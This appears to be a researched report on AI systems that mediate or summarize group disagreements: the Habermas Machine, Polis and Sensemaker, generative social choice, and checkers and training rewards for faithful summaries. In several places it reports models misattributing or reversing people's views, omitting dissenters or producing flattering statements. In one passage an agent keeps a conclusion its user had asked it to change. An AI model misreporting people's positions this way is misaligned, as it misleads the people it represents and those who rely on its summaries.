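To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. These mediators were amateurs with some training, and they could earn a bonus when the group preferred their statement. This experiment had no critique round. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people still agreed with them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

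Another 155 people, who hadn't taken part, rated the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, better at capturing the majority's view and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion than the amateurs'. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements summarized the opinions fairly or included the minority's view, the two ratings closest to measuring misattribution and omission.

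The critiques helped. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had spent longer on it, so the researchers also compared revisions that used the critiques with revisions from a machine that hadn't been given them. People ranked those that used the critiques higher.

Views also converged. The researchers measured a group's agreement as the gap between the shares on each side, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average, and in one set of groups the share that was unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Agreement didn't change when 372 other people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator. In discussions that began with a disagreement, the initial majority grew more often (29% to 32% of the time) than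 the minority (20% to 26%).

In 60% of cases, participants reported that their view hadn't changed, but in 67% they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. Participants must have given both answers in at least 27% of cases, so some people apparently thought the machine had put their existing view better than they had. It may well have, but people also like flattering versions of their opinions, as Fell's participants did, and we can't tell from their approval which happened.

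### How much weight did the minority get?

Tessler and colleagues also tested whether the statements merely repeated the majority's view. They used a program that turns text into a list of 768 numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each question, they embedded a plain "yes" text ("Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes.") and a plain "no" text, and drew a line between the two. They scored each opinion and group statement by its position along that line.

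They then calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would best reproduce each group statement's score. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their opinions also had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, which rose to 0.36 after the critiques.

Suppose a plan's supporters average 0.8 on this line and its opponents, the minority, average 0.2. Giving the opponents a weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.71 × 0.8 + 0.29 × 0.2, or about 0.63. A weight of 0.36 puts it at about 0.58, slightly closer to the opponents.

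This is decent evidence that the machine didn't ignore dissenters. It doesn't show that the machine described them correctly, because the score measures only how far a statement leans towards yes or no. "We have mixed feelings about closing the street" might score between the two camps even if nobody in the group had mixed feelings. A statement that supports the closure but adds a worry about noise could get the same score as one that mentions Ben's buses, though nobody had brought up noise.

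The scores are also rough. Those for people's written opinions explained only about 41% of the variation in how the same people rated their positions. The weights are averages, so a statement that ignored one group's dissenter could be offset by a statement that gave another group's dissenter too much space.

In their 2026 paper, the researchers call the measure imperfect because common ground often involves new ideas and framings that no mixture of the original opinions would produce. A new framing may settle a quarrel, but it is also the part of a statement most likely to credit people with something none of them said.

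### The critics and the replies

MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarizes a response by the political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg. They worry that participants judged the machine's statements partly by how objective the machine seemed, and that this trust may rest on a misunderstanding of design choices such as the ranking method. Someone told that an election had chosen the statement might well assume it was neutral, without realizing that a model had predicted the votes.

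The AI's apparent objectivity can't easily explain why the critiques helped, because an AI wrote both statements that people were comparing. It could help explain why people moved towards the group's position. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence in rounds where a human mediator's statement had won, which suggests that the AI's apparent objectivity wasn't necessary for it. Cohen and Kugelberg call for more research on the question, which the published results don't settle.

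A critique in Communications of the ACM points out that the study didn't measure how participants' attitudes towards each other changed, so the machine may have found compromise wording without easing the underlying tensions. Participants often reported learning about other viewpoints, but that is weak evidence that they respected the people who held them.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández (2025) objects to making agreement the goal, because the machine's process cannot end with a finding that the parties' positions are irreconcilable and counts as a failure without a final agreement. Habermas himself called consensus "unattainable" and thought people should be open to agreement without having to reach it. Palomo Hernández also objects that participants only write and rate texts in private, so they never have to defend a view to someone who rejects it.

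Tessler's team replies that "common ground" means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, even if they don't believe it. A statement could say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. People may also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair.

The reply shows that the machine can report disagreement, but the critic is right that nothing requires it to. The machine selects statements by predicted approval, so it will choose an accurate account of a split only if it predicts that enough people will like it. Other tools, such as the discussion platform Polis, map the disagreement instead of writing one agreed text.

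In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that high rankings can't show whether people worked through their differences or the machine found wording that everyone could tolerate. Flechtner calls the 2024 result "underdetermined", meaning that the data fit both explanations, but doesn't claim that it is wrong.

Flechtner proposes a test called the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations and rank some policies, both before and after the discussion. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how closely their ratings match and how closely their rankings match:

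index = 1 − 2 × average gap between the two

If Amara and Ben's ratings correlate at 0.6 but their rankings at 0.2, the gap is 0.4 and the index for that pair is 0.2. The index rises as people's agreement on reasons comes closer to matching their agreement on policy, so a group can score well even if its members disagree about both.

That would be a useful addition to the Habermas Machine experiments, but it wouldn't detect misattribution because it doesn't take the group statement into account. Flechtner's own evidence comes from 1,320 discussions in groups of five AI agents. Their index rose by about 0.03 when they had detailed instructions on how to deliberate, compared with 0.10 in human citizens' assemblies. The agents' views were also only about a third as diverse as the human groups' at the start. This evidence is less relevant to the Habermas Machine because people supply the opinions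 and critiques, so a lack of diversity among AI agents matters much less there than in systems where agents write the opinions too.

### When an AI rewords a dissenter's message

All members of a Habermas Machine group have equal standing, but in many disputes one person has good reason to fear the others. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI could help such a person by passing on their objections anonymously.

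Ninety-six Koreans took part in 24 chat groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The groups role-played company decisions, such as whom to promote to team leader. The instructions steered seniors towards the safe option and juniors towards the risky one, and participants believed the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, an AI posted its own counterarguments every eight turns. In the other half, the junior could also privately message the AI, which paraphrased the message and posted it as its own opinion. The seniors didn't know about this channel.

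The juniors' average results were:

| | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments plus paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |
| Psychological safety (1–7) | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalized (1–7) | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process (1–7) | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors with the private channel wrote more, although the increase wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They also felt less psychologically safe (free to disagree), less satisfied and less influential. Their satisfaction was highest when the AI only made its own arguments, so the presence of an AI wasn't the problem.

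The interviews suggest that seniors often dismissed the AI's messages. One said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." This did the junior little harm when the AI was making its own arguments, but when it was passing on the junior's view, the junior watched the group ignore that view and couldn't say whose it was. Some participants also disliked the rewording, and one complained that the AI had conveyed an idea "too formally". Others had to wait for the AI's next turn while the conversation moved on.

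Only 12 juniors used the private channel, in a 20-minute role-play, so the size of these effects is very uncertain. In a workplace where open dissent could get someone fired, an ignored message might still be better than silence. Lee and colleagues suggest, but did not test, letting senders preview, edit and approve the paraphrase and choose when to post it. This should help with the wording, but probably not with seniors who ignore anything an AI posts.

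The method also creates a problem for anyone who summarizes the chat later, because the transcript attributes the junior's objection to the AI. A summary that accurately reflects the transcript would report that the AI raised a concern and might list the junior as having none.

### AI representatives and their corrections

On Habermolt, the website where AI agents write opinions in their users' names, users don't need to be present for the discussions. An agent first interviews its user and keeps notes. It can then join discussions on its own, write an opinion of two to four sentences from those notes, propose group statements and rank everyone else's. The site picks a winning statement by the Schulze method and updates the result whenever the rankings change.

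If an agent misstates its user's opinion before the summarizing begins, a group statement that accurately reflects what the agents said will repeat the error.

The agents' instructions probably encourage them to leave out qualifications. They require a clear claim in the first sentence and forbid "however", "on the other hand" and any other hedging. Low and colleagues wanted to avoid bland, balanced answers, and they do tell an agent to say that it has no clear position when its notes don't reveal one. But some people's positions include a qualification. Ben's agent, for example, would struggle to write that he isn't against closing the street, only against closing it too soon.

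The users' corrections fit this suspicion. Several softened claims that were too strong, changing "essential" to "supporting" and "always" to "generally". Others added a second view that the agent had left out, and one user asked for simpler language. Users made only 15 correction requests, about half of them after an email pointed out likely errors, so the requests show what can go wrong but not how often.

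Users correct an opinion by telling the agent what is wrong and having it rewrite the text, but this can also fail. One user objected to an argument by pointing out that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded this in its rewrite but kept the conclusion about world government that the user was trying to change, and the user gave up. Nine of the 12 exchanges with a correction request ended with a saved revision, and in two of those the user had added substantial text by hand.

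Only 8 of the 91 people whose agents run on the site have ever revised an opinion, even though a weekly email shows each user the action that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent them. It seems more likely that many of the other 83 never looked at what their agents wrote than that they were all happy with it, so their silence shouldn't count as approval.

The site also can't distinguish an opinion the agent got wrong, which the user never held, from one the user once held but has since changed. Low and colleagues suggest asking users which applies. At present, correcting the agent's notes affects only what it writes next, and its earlier opinions on similar questions stay unchanged unless the user finds and fixes each one.

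The researchers used two AI judges to compare the site's winning statements with those from nine other methods. Both judges rated the site's method as the most representative of users' views. Their ratings differed sharply for a method that prompted a single model for the most specific position the majority supported. One judge rated its statement as more representative than a baseline text in 26% of clear cases, and the other did so in 87%. The researchers didn't ask users how well the statements represented them, which would have been worthwhile given how much the judges differed.

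### Agreeing with a statement and being described by it

Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments answered the question "Do you personally agree with this statement?" Ben could truthfully say yes to "We want a street that is safe and easy to get around," but so could nearly everyone in town, including people who would never close the street.

Ben might even accept "We want the street closed this summer" because he is tired of arguing or thinks the vote was fair. His acceptance would be a real commitment, and a later summary should report it. But it would be a concession, like Olga's about the almanac, so the summary would be wrong to say that he wanted the street closed this summer.

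A summary can also describe each person correctly but do badly as a group statement. "Amara and Chloe want the street closed this summer; Ben would wait for the buses" is accurate about all three people, but it might do badly because it doesn't state what the group wants. A model trained on approval could learn to avoid such sentences.

A mediator could write two texts. The first would set out each person's position, and only that person could approve or correct their own entry. The second would propose a statement for the whole group, and everyone would vote on it. If someone lost that vote, their entry in the first text would stay as they had approved it.

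## Public deliberation platforms that collect, group and summarize opinions

A mediator that writes on behalf of a group can credit its members with things none of them said. Polis, an open-source platform for public consultations, mostly avoids this by having people vote on each other's statements. It became well known when Taiwan used it to discuss how to regulate Uber, and governments in several other countries have since tried it.

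An organizer sets a question and supplies some opening statements. Participants see one statement at a time and choose agree, disagree or pass. They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to anyone. The software puts the votes in a grid, with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces the grid to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and uses the map to divide the participants into groups.

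### A score that a majority can't win alone

Polis looks for common ground with a score called group-informed consensus. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page by the nonprofit that maintains Polis, explains the calculation. For each group, the software estimates the chance that a member would agree with a statement:

estimate = (number who agreed + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

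It then multiplies the groups' estimates together. Suppose 98 people mostly want their street closed to cars soon, while a group of 18 worries about the buses:

| Statement | Large group | Small group | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Close the street this summer" | 89 of 98 agree | 1 of 18 agrees | 78% agree | 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.09 |
| "Close the street once the bus route has moved" | 69 of 98 agree | 14 of 18 agree | 72% agree | 0.70 × 0.75 = 0.525 |

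The first statement has more supporters, but the second scores nearly six times as high because both groups mostly accept it.

The added 1 and 2 give a group with no votes an estimate of one half. They also make opposition from very small groups count less. Three people who all disagree produce an estimate of 1/5, whereas 98 who all disagree produce 1/100. Scores fall as the number of groups rises. A statement with an estimate of 0.8 in every group scores 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five, so comparing scores from different conversations makes little sense.

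### What a vote records

A count such as "14 of these 18 people agreed with this sentence" is accurate without anyone having to paraphrase the sentence. Organizers can't edit a statement after people have voted on it. They can only reject it and submit a new version, which people must vote on separately.

If Ben votes "disagree" on "Close the street this summer", his vote doesn't show whether he objects to the closure or the date. Counting him as an opponent of the closure would reverse his position, as the bad summary of the thread did. Tessler and colleagues note that tools built on short statements and votes may miss the reasoning behind people's views.

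Polis also automatically records a vote of agreement from each statement's author, though some people might submit a view only to find out how many others hold it. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) used authors' other votes in Polis conversations to predict whether they agreed with their own statements. The method predicted disagreement for 18.5% of the 6,980 statements it could score. Many of these predictions are probably wrong, so the true share could be much lower.

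### Groups that the software has to find

The software sorts participants into two to five groups, so it isn't designed to report a single group. It reported two groups in about three-quarters of the conversations in Gelauff's main analysis. Each new calculation starts from the previous one, so the final groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. When Gelauff regrouped the final votes of 112 conversations without that history, the number of groups stayed the same in 70, rose in 33 and fell in nine.

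Neither set of groups is necessarily better. But facilitators and journalists often lead with the number of groups as a finding about the public, even though a result like "residents fall into two camps" may depend partly on the software's settings.

Naming a group after one opinion can also attribute that opinion to members who never expressed it. Suppose the software puts Dev with people who worry about buses because he votes like them on parking and trees. A report that calls them "the buses-first group" attributes that view to Dev, who may have passed on the statement about buses or never seen it. The report can avoid this by giving the number of members who voted on that statement and how they voted.

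### Guessing the missing votes

Many participants vote on only a fraction of the statements. In conversations where new statements kept appearing, the median participant voted on about 15% of those available, according to Gelauff.

In *Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, Small, Vendrov and colleagues (2023) tested whether a language model could use a participant's earlier votes to predict whether that person would agree with another statement. The model's confidence was almost perfectly calibrated, meaning that when it gave a 90% chance of agreement, people agreed about 90% of the time.

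About one in ten of those predictions would still attribute a view to someone who didn't hold it. Small and colleagues warn that the errors could systematically misrepresent people whose opinions don't follow the usual ideological patterns. They suggest publishing real and predicted votes side by side and reject any use of predictions to replace participants.

A newer system had much more information to work from. Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe a teaching tool built on interviews with 90 people in the US about the minimum wage and hiring. GPT-4.1 read each transcript and predicted how much the person would support two policies. Its predictions matched the votes people had given before the interview 82% of the time, even though the interviewer had asked about those topics. A few of the mismatches could have come from people changing their minds during the interview.

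Agora then has the model choose audio clips that support its prediction. If the prediction is wrong, students may hear someone's real voice apparently arguing for a view that person rejects. Checking the clips against the recording wouldn't reveal the error, because the person did say those words.

### Reports written by language models

A table of votes is of little use to a mayor, so someone has to write a report, which can take dozens of hours. Small's team tried using Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write one for a 2018 conversation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, in which about 2,000 of the area's 65,000 residents took part.

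One of Claude's summaries included the sentence "Group 0 mostly disagreed with comments related to the opioid crisis." Readers can't tell from this what the group disagreed with. It may have thought the crisis was exaggerated, or rejected harsh remarks about addicts. The researchers noticed the problem and suggested saying which side the group was on.

A later version of Claude could process every comment at once, and its summary was more specific. According to that summary, Group 0 agreed more with treating addiction as a health issue, and Group 1 agreed more with harsher sentences for drug users. Even this could mislead readers, because the summary would be true if 40% of Group 1 and 20% of Group 0 wanted harsher sentences, although most people in both groups didn't want them.

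Small and colleagues warned that such reports could contain invented details, and that political bias could affect what the model emphasized. They also expected omissions, which are hard to notice. They planned to show each summary to the participants it described, and proposed having a model score how well a summary represents each comment so that a human editor could check the most poorly represented comments first.

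*Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) identifies another fault in the same experiment. The team had asked Claude to write new statements that residents were likely to agree on, and the paper compares these with statements that residents had actually endorsed. Claude wrote, "Our infrastructure and public amenities could use continued improvement and investment." Residents had written, "Bowling Green needs more competitive cable rates," and 550 people agreed while 20 disagreed. Another popular statement complained that developers with a financial interest were "calling the shots".

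Connor argues that Claude smoothed over these conflicts and turned residents' demands of local government into statements that made "we" responsible for improving the city. Nobody in Bowling Green voted on Claude's statements, though many people might well have agreed with them because they contain little to reject.

Claude had worked from its own earlier summary, which listed topics people agreed on but not the views they shared. A current model would probably write more specifically, but it couldn't recover details missing from its input.

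### Sensemaker and Talk to the City

Sensemaker, an open-source tool from Google's Jigsaw unit, relies more on a language model. The model generates topics and subtopics, sorts the statements into them and summarizes each topic, using the votes to find where participants agree and disagree. The summaries link to the statements they are based on.

Talk to the City, from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, can also handle survey answers and interview transcripts that nobody has voted on. A model extracts short claims from each text and sorts them by topic. Each claim links to the passage it came from.

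Extracting claims involves paraphrasing, which Polis avoids. From Ben's message about the street, a model might correctly extract "The bus route should move before the street closes" or wrongly extract "The street should stay open". A reader can spot the mistake by following the link to his message. But a link to one comment doesn't show how many people share the view, and there are no links to comments that the summary omits.

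*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) mentions that Talk to the City has also let people chat with the perspectives it collects. Users will presumably ask the chatbot about things the original speakers never addressed, and it must then either decline to answer or make up a view for those speakers.

In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tested a model that spoke for absent people, such as local business owners, at a 19-person student assembly on campus sustainability. The students found this useful for starting discussions, but one warned that it could become a poor substitute for inviting those people. Fulay and Roy recommend presenting the model's output as a prompt for discussion, not as anybody's authentic view.

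### Deployments in 2025 and 2026

In early 2025, Bowling Green held a second Polis conversation, this time with Sensemaker analysing the results. Nearly 8,000 residents took part, about four times as many as in 2018. They submitted roughly 4,000 statements and cast more than a million votes.

Most conversations are far smaller. The median conversation in Gelauff's collection of 119 had 332 participants. PolisNL, a Dutch version, had published ten conversations by 2025, with 118 to 1,213 participants each. Gelauff also lists a version used by Britain's Department for Education in 2025 and 2026, and one for a Hawaiian state project on economic recovery in 2025. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes a Taiwanese consultation on AI governance in which ChatGPT summarized each opinion group from the statements that stood out in it.

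These figures measure participation, not accuracy. Gelauff found no earlier study of Polis results at scale, and the 2026 analysis checked the groups but not the written reports. But when an organizer publishes the votes, anyone can look up the numbers behind a sentence like "Group A supports the closure".

### Choosing statements that represent everyone

Polis can select only from statements that people submitted. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes having a language model write a short list of statements, called a slate, with a mathematical guarantee of fair representation. The statements on a slate can contradict each other because the method, unlike the Habermas Machine, doesn't look for one text that everybody accepts.

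Suppose there are *n* participants and *k* statements. The guarantee, called balanced justified representation, requires a way of matching each participant to one statement so that every statement gets *n*/*k* people, rounded up or down. Under that matching, there must be no group of people, possible statement and rating *r* for which all of this is true:

1. The group has at least *n*/*k* members.
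2. Every member would rate the statement *r* or higher.
3. Every member rates their own matched statement below *r*.

The ratings measure how well a statement captures a person's view, which is closer to accuracy than asking whether they agree with it.

To choose five statements for 100 people, the method scores each candidate statement by the lowest rating among the 20 people who would rate it highest. It picks the statement with the highest score, matches those 20 people to it, and repeats the search with everyone else.

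Suppose 20 people would all have rated some other statement at least 5, but all rated their matched statements below 5. When the method chose a statement for the first of them to be set aside, all 20 were still available, so it could have chosen their statement. It must therefore have chosen one that everyone it set aside at that step rated at least 5, including that first person, which contradicts the assumption.

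The proof assumes that the language model predicts every person's rating of every statement correctly and always finds the best possible statement, but real models do neither. When Fish and colleagues had GPT-4o predict people's ratings of statements about abortion, it was off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6.

### What smaller groups can expect

Even with a perfect model, the guarantee can leave most of a group poorly represented. Once one member of a group of 20 has a good enough match, the other 19 are too few to be entitled to a statement of their own, and all of them could have poor matches. Reporting that a statement represents 20 particular people could therefore misattribute it to some of them.

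Smaller groups have no claim. The 18 people who worried about buses, out of 116 participants, would need at least 24 members if the slate had five statements, but only 17 if it had seven. Whether the slate must take account of them can therefore depend on how many statements the organizer wants. In Polis, their opposition lowers a statement's score in either case.

In a pilot, Fish and colleagues collected views on abortion from 100 US residents and generated five statements. They then asked 100 new people to rate the statements, and assigned 20 people to each statement in the way that gave the highest average rating. Of these 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". A set of statements that GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt did nearly as well, with 78.

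The researchers also looked for groups that would have preferred a statement from the other slate. The largest had five members, well short of the 20 needed to violate the guarantee. All five gave the top rating to a statement that abortion should be a crime in every case. The people whose opinions went into the slate never saw it, so the pilot didn't test whether the slate misreported them.

*Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025) replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length, so a group can claim a share of the words in proportion to its size. In a 100-word slate, the 18 people could claim 15 words, enough for "We don't oppose closing the street, only closing it before the bus route moves," but three people could claim only two words.

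This version also allows for errors by the model. When the errors are larger, the guarantee covers a group only if the group is larger and its members prefer the missing statement more strongly. The method can run without anyone knowing how large the errors are, but then nobody can tell how strong the guarantee is.

For important decisions, Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on both the slate and statements they wrote themselves. Organizers would adopt the slate only if the votes on those statements didn't reveal a large enough group that the slate had failed to represent.

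### Learning from field records

Researchers can use the record of a real consultation to check who voted on what and whether a report's numbers are right, but not to learn what the same people would have done on a different platform. For example, Gelauff found that participants cast a median of 33 votes in their first session when the list of statements was short enough to finish, compared with 27 when it was much longer. A short list may encourage people to finish, but the conversations also had different organizers, topics and participants.

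Polis normally shows people popular statements more often. All else equal, after ten votes a statement that everyone has agreed with gets 121 times the weight of one that everyone has rejected. A bug switched this weighting off from March 2025 to July 2026. Gelauff suggests comparing conversations from that period with others to learn how the weighting affects the results. The comparison would not be a randomized trial, but it would provide better evidence than most field records do.

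Gelauff cites one randomized trial, by Venkat in 2024, in which a nationally representative sample saw summaries produced by different methods. Participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice method than by the one from Polis. The trial measured how well represented people felt, so the Polis summary could still have been more accurate.

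## Trials of training methods and checks

Polis can count votes, but most disputes leave only the messages that people wrote. Checking a summary of one means comparing its sentences with those messages, which could work like this:

1. List what each person asserts, denies and leaves open, and note which message each entry comes from.
2. Draft the summary from that list.
3. Split the draft into attributed claims.
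4. Compare each claim with the named person's own messages and label it entailed, contradicted or neutral.
5. Reject any claim that a standing denial contradicts. A denial stands until the person withdraws it.
6. Swap names or sides in the thread and see whether the summary treats anyone differently.
7. Let each person correct the line about them.

Researchers have tried most of these steps separately, usually on other kinds of text. Apparently nobody has tried the whole procedure on a real dispute.

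| Step | Tested? |
|---|---|
| 1. List positions | Partly, through tests of stance detection |
| 2. Draft from the list | Partly; drafting from notes on each speech evened out the coverage of parliamentary debates |
| 3 and 4. Split and compare | Yes, on news articles, interviews and council meetings |
| 5. Let denials block claims | No, this is a proposal |
| 6. Swap names or sides | Only for political requests to chatbots |
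| 7. Personal correction | Only in simulations and small trials |

### Running the procedure on the street thread

The thread has six messages. Amara wrote the first, Ben the second and fourth, Chloe the third, and Dev the last two. Step 1 gives this list, with message numbers in brackets:

| | Asserts | Denies | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amara | She supports the closure (1) | | |
| Ben | He is against closing before the bus route moves (2) | Being against the closure (2); wanting to keep driving (4) | |
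| Chloe | Ben only wants to keep driving (3) | | |
| Dev | | | Whether to close the street (6) |

Dev's ambulance joke (5) gets no entry because it makes no clear claim.

Suppose the model then ignores the list and writes, "Amara supports closing the street. Ben opposes it because he wants to keep driving. Dev is undecided." Steps 3 to 5 would give:

| Attributed claim | That person's own messages | Result |
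|---|---|---|
| Amara supports the closure | Entailed (1) | Keep |
| Ben opposes the closure | Contradicted (2) | Reject |
| Ben wants to keep driving | Contradicted (4) | Reject |
| Dev is undecided | Entailed (6) | Keep |

A checker that searched the whole thread might accept the third claim because Chloe's message supports it, so step 4 uses only the named person's messages. The checker also needs any message that person was answering, clearly marked as someone else's words.

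Step 5 is a backup for step 4. Step 4 caught both errors here, but real checkers miss many, and a claim is easier to compare with two short denials than with everything Ben wrote. A denial should block only claims about what someone thinks, so the councillor who denies voting for the budget can't use that denial to remove his vote from the summary.

None of these checks reveals that the draft also leaves out Chloe. To find omissions, the program has to start from the list of people and check that each one appears in the summary.

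For step 6, the program could swap Amara's and Ben's names throughout the thread and summarize it again. Only the names in the summary should change. The program could also test a reversed version of Ben's message, in which he isn't *for* closing the street but does want the bus route moved. If the model turns "not against" into "against" but reports "not for" correctly, it is treating the two sides differently.

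Finally, Ben sees his line next to the messages it came from. If he has changed his mind since writing them, his new view should go on the list alongside the old one.

### How many unsupported claims do checkers catch?

Step 4 is still necessary despite better models. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) cites an October 2026 leaderboard of how often models add unsupported material when summarizing a supplied text. The rates for the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%.

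The two men's company sells a checker called GauntletScore. Two fast AI models examine every claim, and a slower third model joins unless the first two both confidently find the claim supported. Evidence against a claim counts only if two models agree on it.

They tested it on LLM-AggreFact, a public collection of 29,320 claims from 11 datasets, each with a source text and a human verdict. Its balanced accuracy was 79.5%, level with the best single model on the public leaderboard. Two of the datasets are closer to a dispute than the rest, because they contain summaries of interviews and of council meetings:

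| | Interviews: supported claims kept | Interviews: unsupported claims caught | Meetings: supported claims kept | Meetings: unsupported claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 91% | 58% | 88% | 73% |
| Reader A alone | 98% | 47% | 97% | 65% |
| Reader B alone | 97% | 43% | 97% | 61% |

So a good checker in late 2026 still misses about two in five of the unsupported claims about interviews.

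Of the 726 interview claims, 172 (24%) were unsupported. Used as a filter, GauntletScore would remove 100 of those along with 48 supported claims, leaving a set in which 12% are unsupported. Reader A alone would remove 81 unsupported claims and 13 supported ones, leaving 14%. The more elaborate GauntletScore would therefore remove 19 more unsupported claims than Reader A, but also 35 more supported ones.

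In a dispute, deleting a true claim may remove someone's position altogether. Sending rejected claims back for rewriting would be better, and the extra strictness then seems worthwhile. A developer might also drop the rule that two readers must agree before a contradiction counts. Hobbs and Hinson adopted it because false alarms waste experts' time, but a false alarm about Ben's position only requires rereading two sentences.

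The results support splitting the summary up before checking it. On news articles, GauntletScore caught 33 of 57 unsupported claims and Reader A caught 21. GauntletScore's extra catches included summaries that had swapped two sides. Of the 15 claims that only GauntletScore got right, eight depended on reading a summary one sentence at a time. AI agents did this error analysis and no person checked it, so the count of eight is rough.

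Splitting can go too far, though. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026), a study of AI systems that store notes for later use, gave a checker valid notes and asked it to confirm up to four additional points, all true. With four extra points, the share of valid notes accepted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% when the checker was Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% when it was Llama, but barely changed when it was Qwen. It seems safer to ask one question at a time, at least until a developer has tested the model in use.

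The same study found that several plausible statements scattered through a history made checkers more likely to accept a conclusion that didn't follow from them. If Ben mentions his car, complains about a detour and objects to the timing, a checker could easily accept that he opposes the closure, though he has never said so.

The wording of the question matters too. *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on summaries that a model updates as a text grows, uses a prompt that could serve as a template. The checker receives a numbered list of claims and, for each one, writes a one-sentence explanation followed by "entailed", "contradicted" or "neutral". The "neutral" label is useful because it separates a view that Ben rejected from one he never mentioned. Putting all the claims in one prompt means fewer requests, but given the results with Gemma, someone should test whether it lowers accuracy.

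A claim can also pass the check because the summary leaves out who made it. If a summary says "The buses have to come first", a checker will find support in Ben's message, although the summary has turned his condition into a fact. *What Breaks When Facts Become Stories?* (2026) compared AI summaries of news events with AI stories about them and found that lost attribution was more common in the summaries. Step 3 should therefore identify who holds each view and treat any unattributed view as the summary's own.

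Checking also costs money. Readers A and B settled only 20% of the claims by themselves, so at that rate a summary with 20 attributed claims would need about 56 readings, 40 from the fast models and 16 from the slow one. Cheaper panels are possible. Hobbs and Hinson cite a study by Onofri and Di Pietro in which ten small models together came within 2.9 points of a leading model's balanced accuracy at about 1/64 of the price. Either cost is probably trivial for a dispute among neighbours, but may not be for a consultation with 8,000 participants.

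### Tying claims to quotations

Some checks don't need an AI model. If a summary has to quote the message behind each claim, ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear in that message. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which accompanies the broadcasters' audit, calls for exact quotations attributed to the right speaker and clear attribution of opinions.

Searching the source for the quoted words would catch invented quotations, but not real ones attributed to the wrong person, such as the words ChatGPT wrongly attributed to Zelensky. In a thread, the software can at least confirm that the quoted message carries the right person's name.

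An exact quotation may still mislead if it is too short, as it would if a summary quoted only "I'm against doing it" from Ben. Quoting whole sentences, along with the sentence before and after, can help but makes the summary longer. A paraphrase is shorter but can shift the meaning slightly. In one of the toolkit's examples, ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", but its source had suggested that he lacked "preparation".

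No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have measured how much requiring quotations reduces misattribution in summaries of disputes. But quotations make errors easier for readers to find, which is a good enough reason to require them where space allows.

### Training that rewards faithfulness

Checks repair a summary after the model has written it. Developers can also use a checker during training so that the model makes fewer errors. In a common version, the model writes several answers to the same request, an AI judge scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

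Everything then depends on what the judge rewards. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, compared several rewards on two small models. One reward counted only support: an answer scored 1 if every sentence had support and 0 if any sentence didn't. Another counted only coverage, measured with a checklist of points that a good answer to that question should include. A third combined them:

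reward = 0.5 × support + 0.4 × coverage + 0.1 × relevance

Relevance is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model, and 0 otherwise. An answer that covers all the required points gets a coverage score of 0.8, and optional points can raise it to 1.

Suppose the checklist for the street thread has four required points, one for each person, and no optional ones. Leaving out the relevance term, three possible summaries would score:

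| Summary | Support only | Coverage only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amara supports the closure." | 1 | 0.2 | 0.58 |
| All four people, all correct | 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| All four people, but Ben reversed | 0 | 0.6 | 0.24 |

Under the support-only reward, a model doesn't score higher for mentioning Ben, Chloe or Dev, and it could lose the whole reward if it gets one of them wrong. Under the coverage-only reward, the accurate summary about Amara alone gets a third of the score of the summary that reverses Ben's position. The combined reward ranks the complete and correct summary highest.

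The actual results followed this pattern. These are for Qwen3-4B:

| Training reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Coverage score | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 |
| Coverage only | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 |
| Combined | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 |

With the second model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, the support-only reward raised fully supported answers from 21% to 51% but lowered coverage from 0.36 to 0.16. The combined reward raised fully supported answers to 38% and coverage to 0.46.

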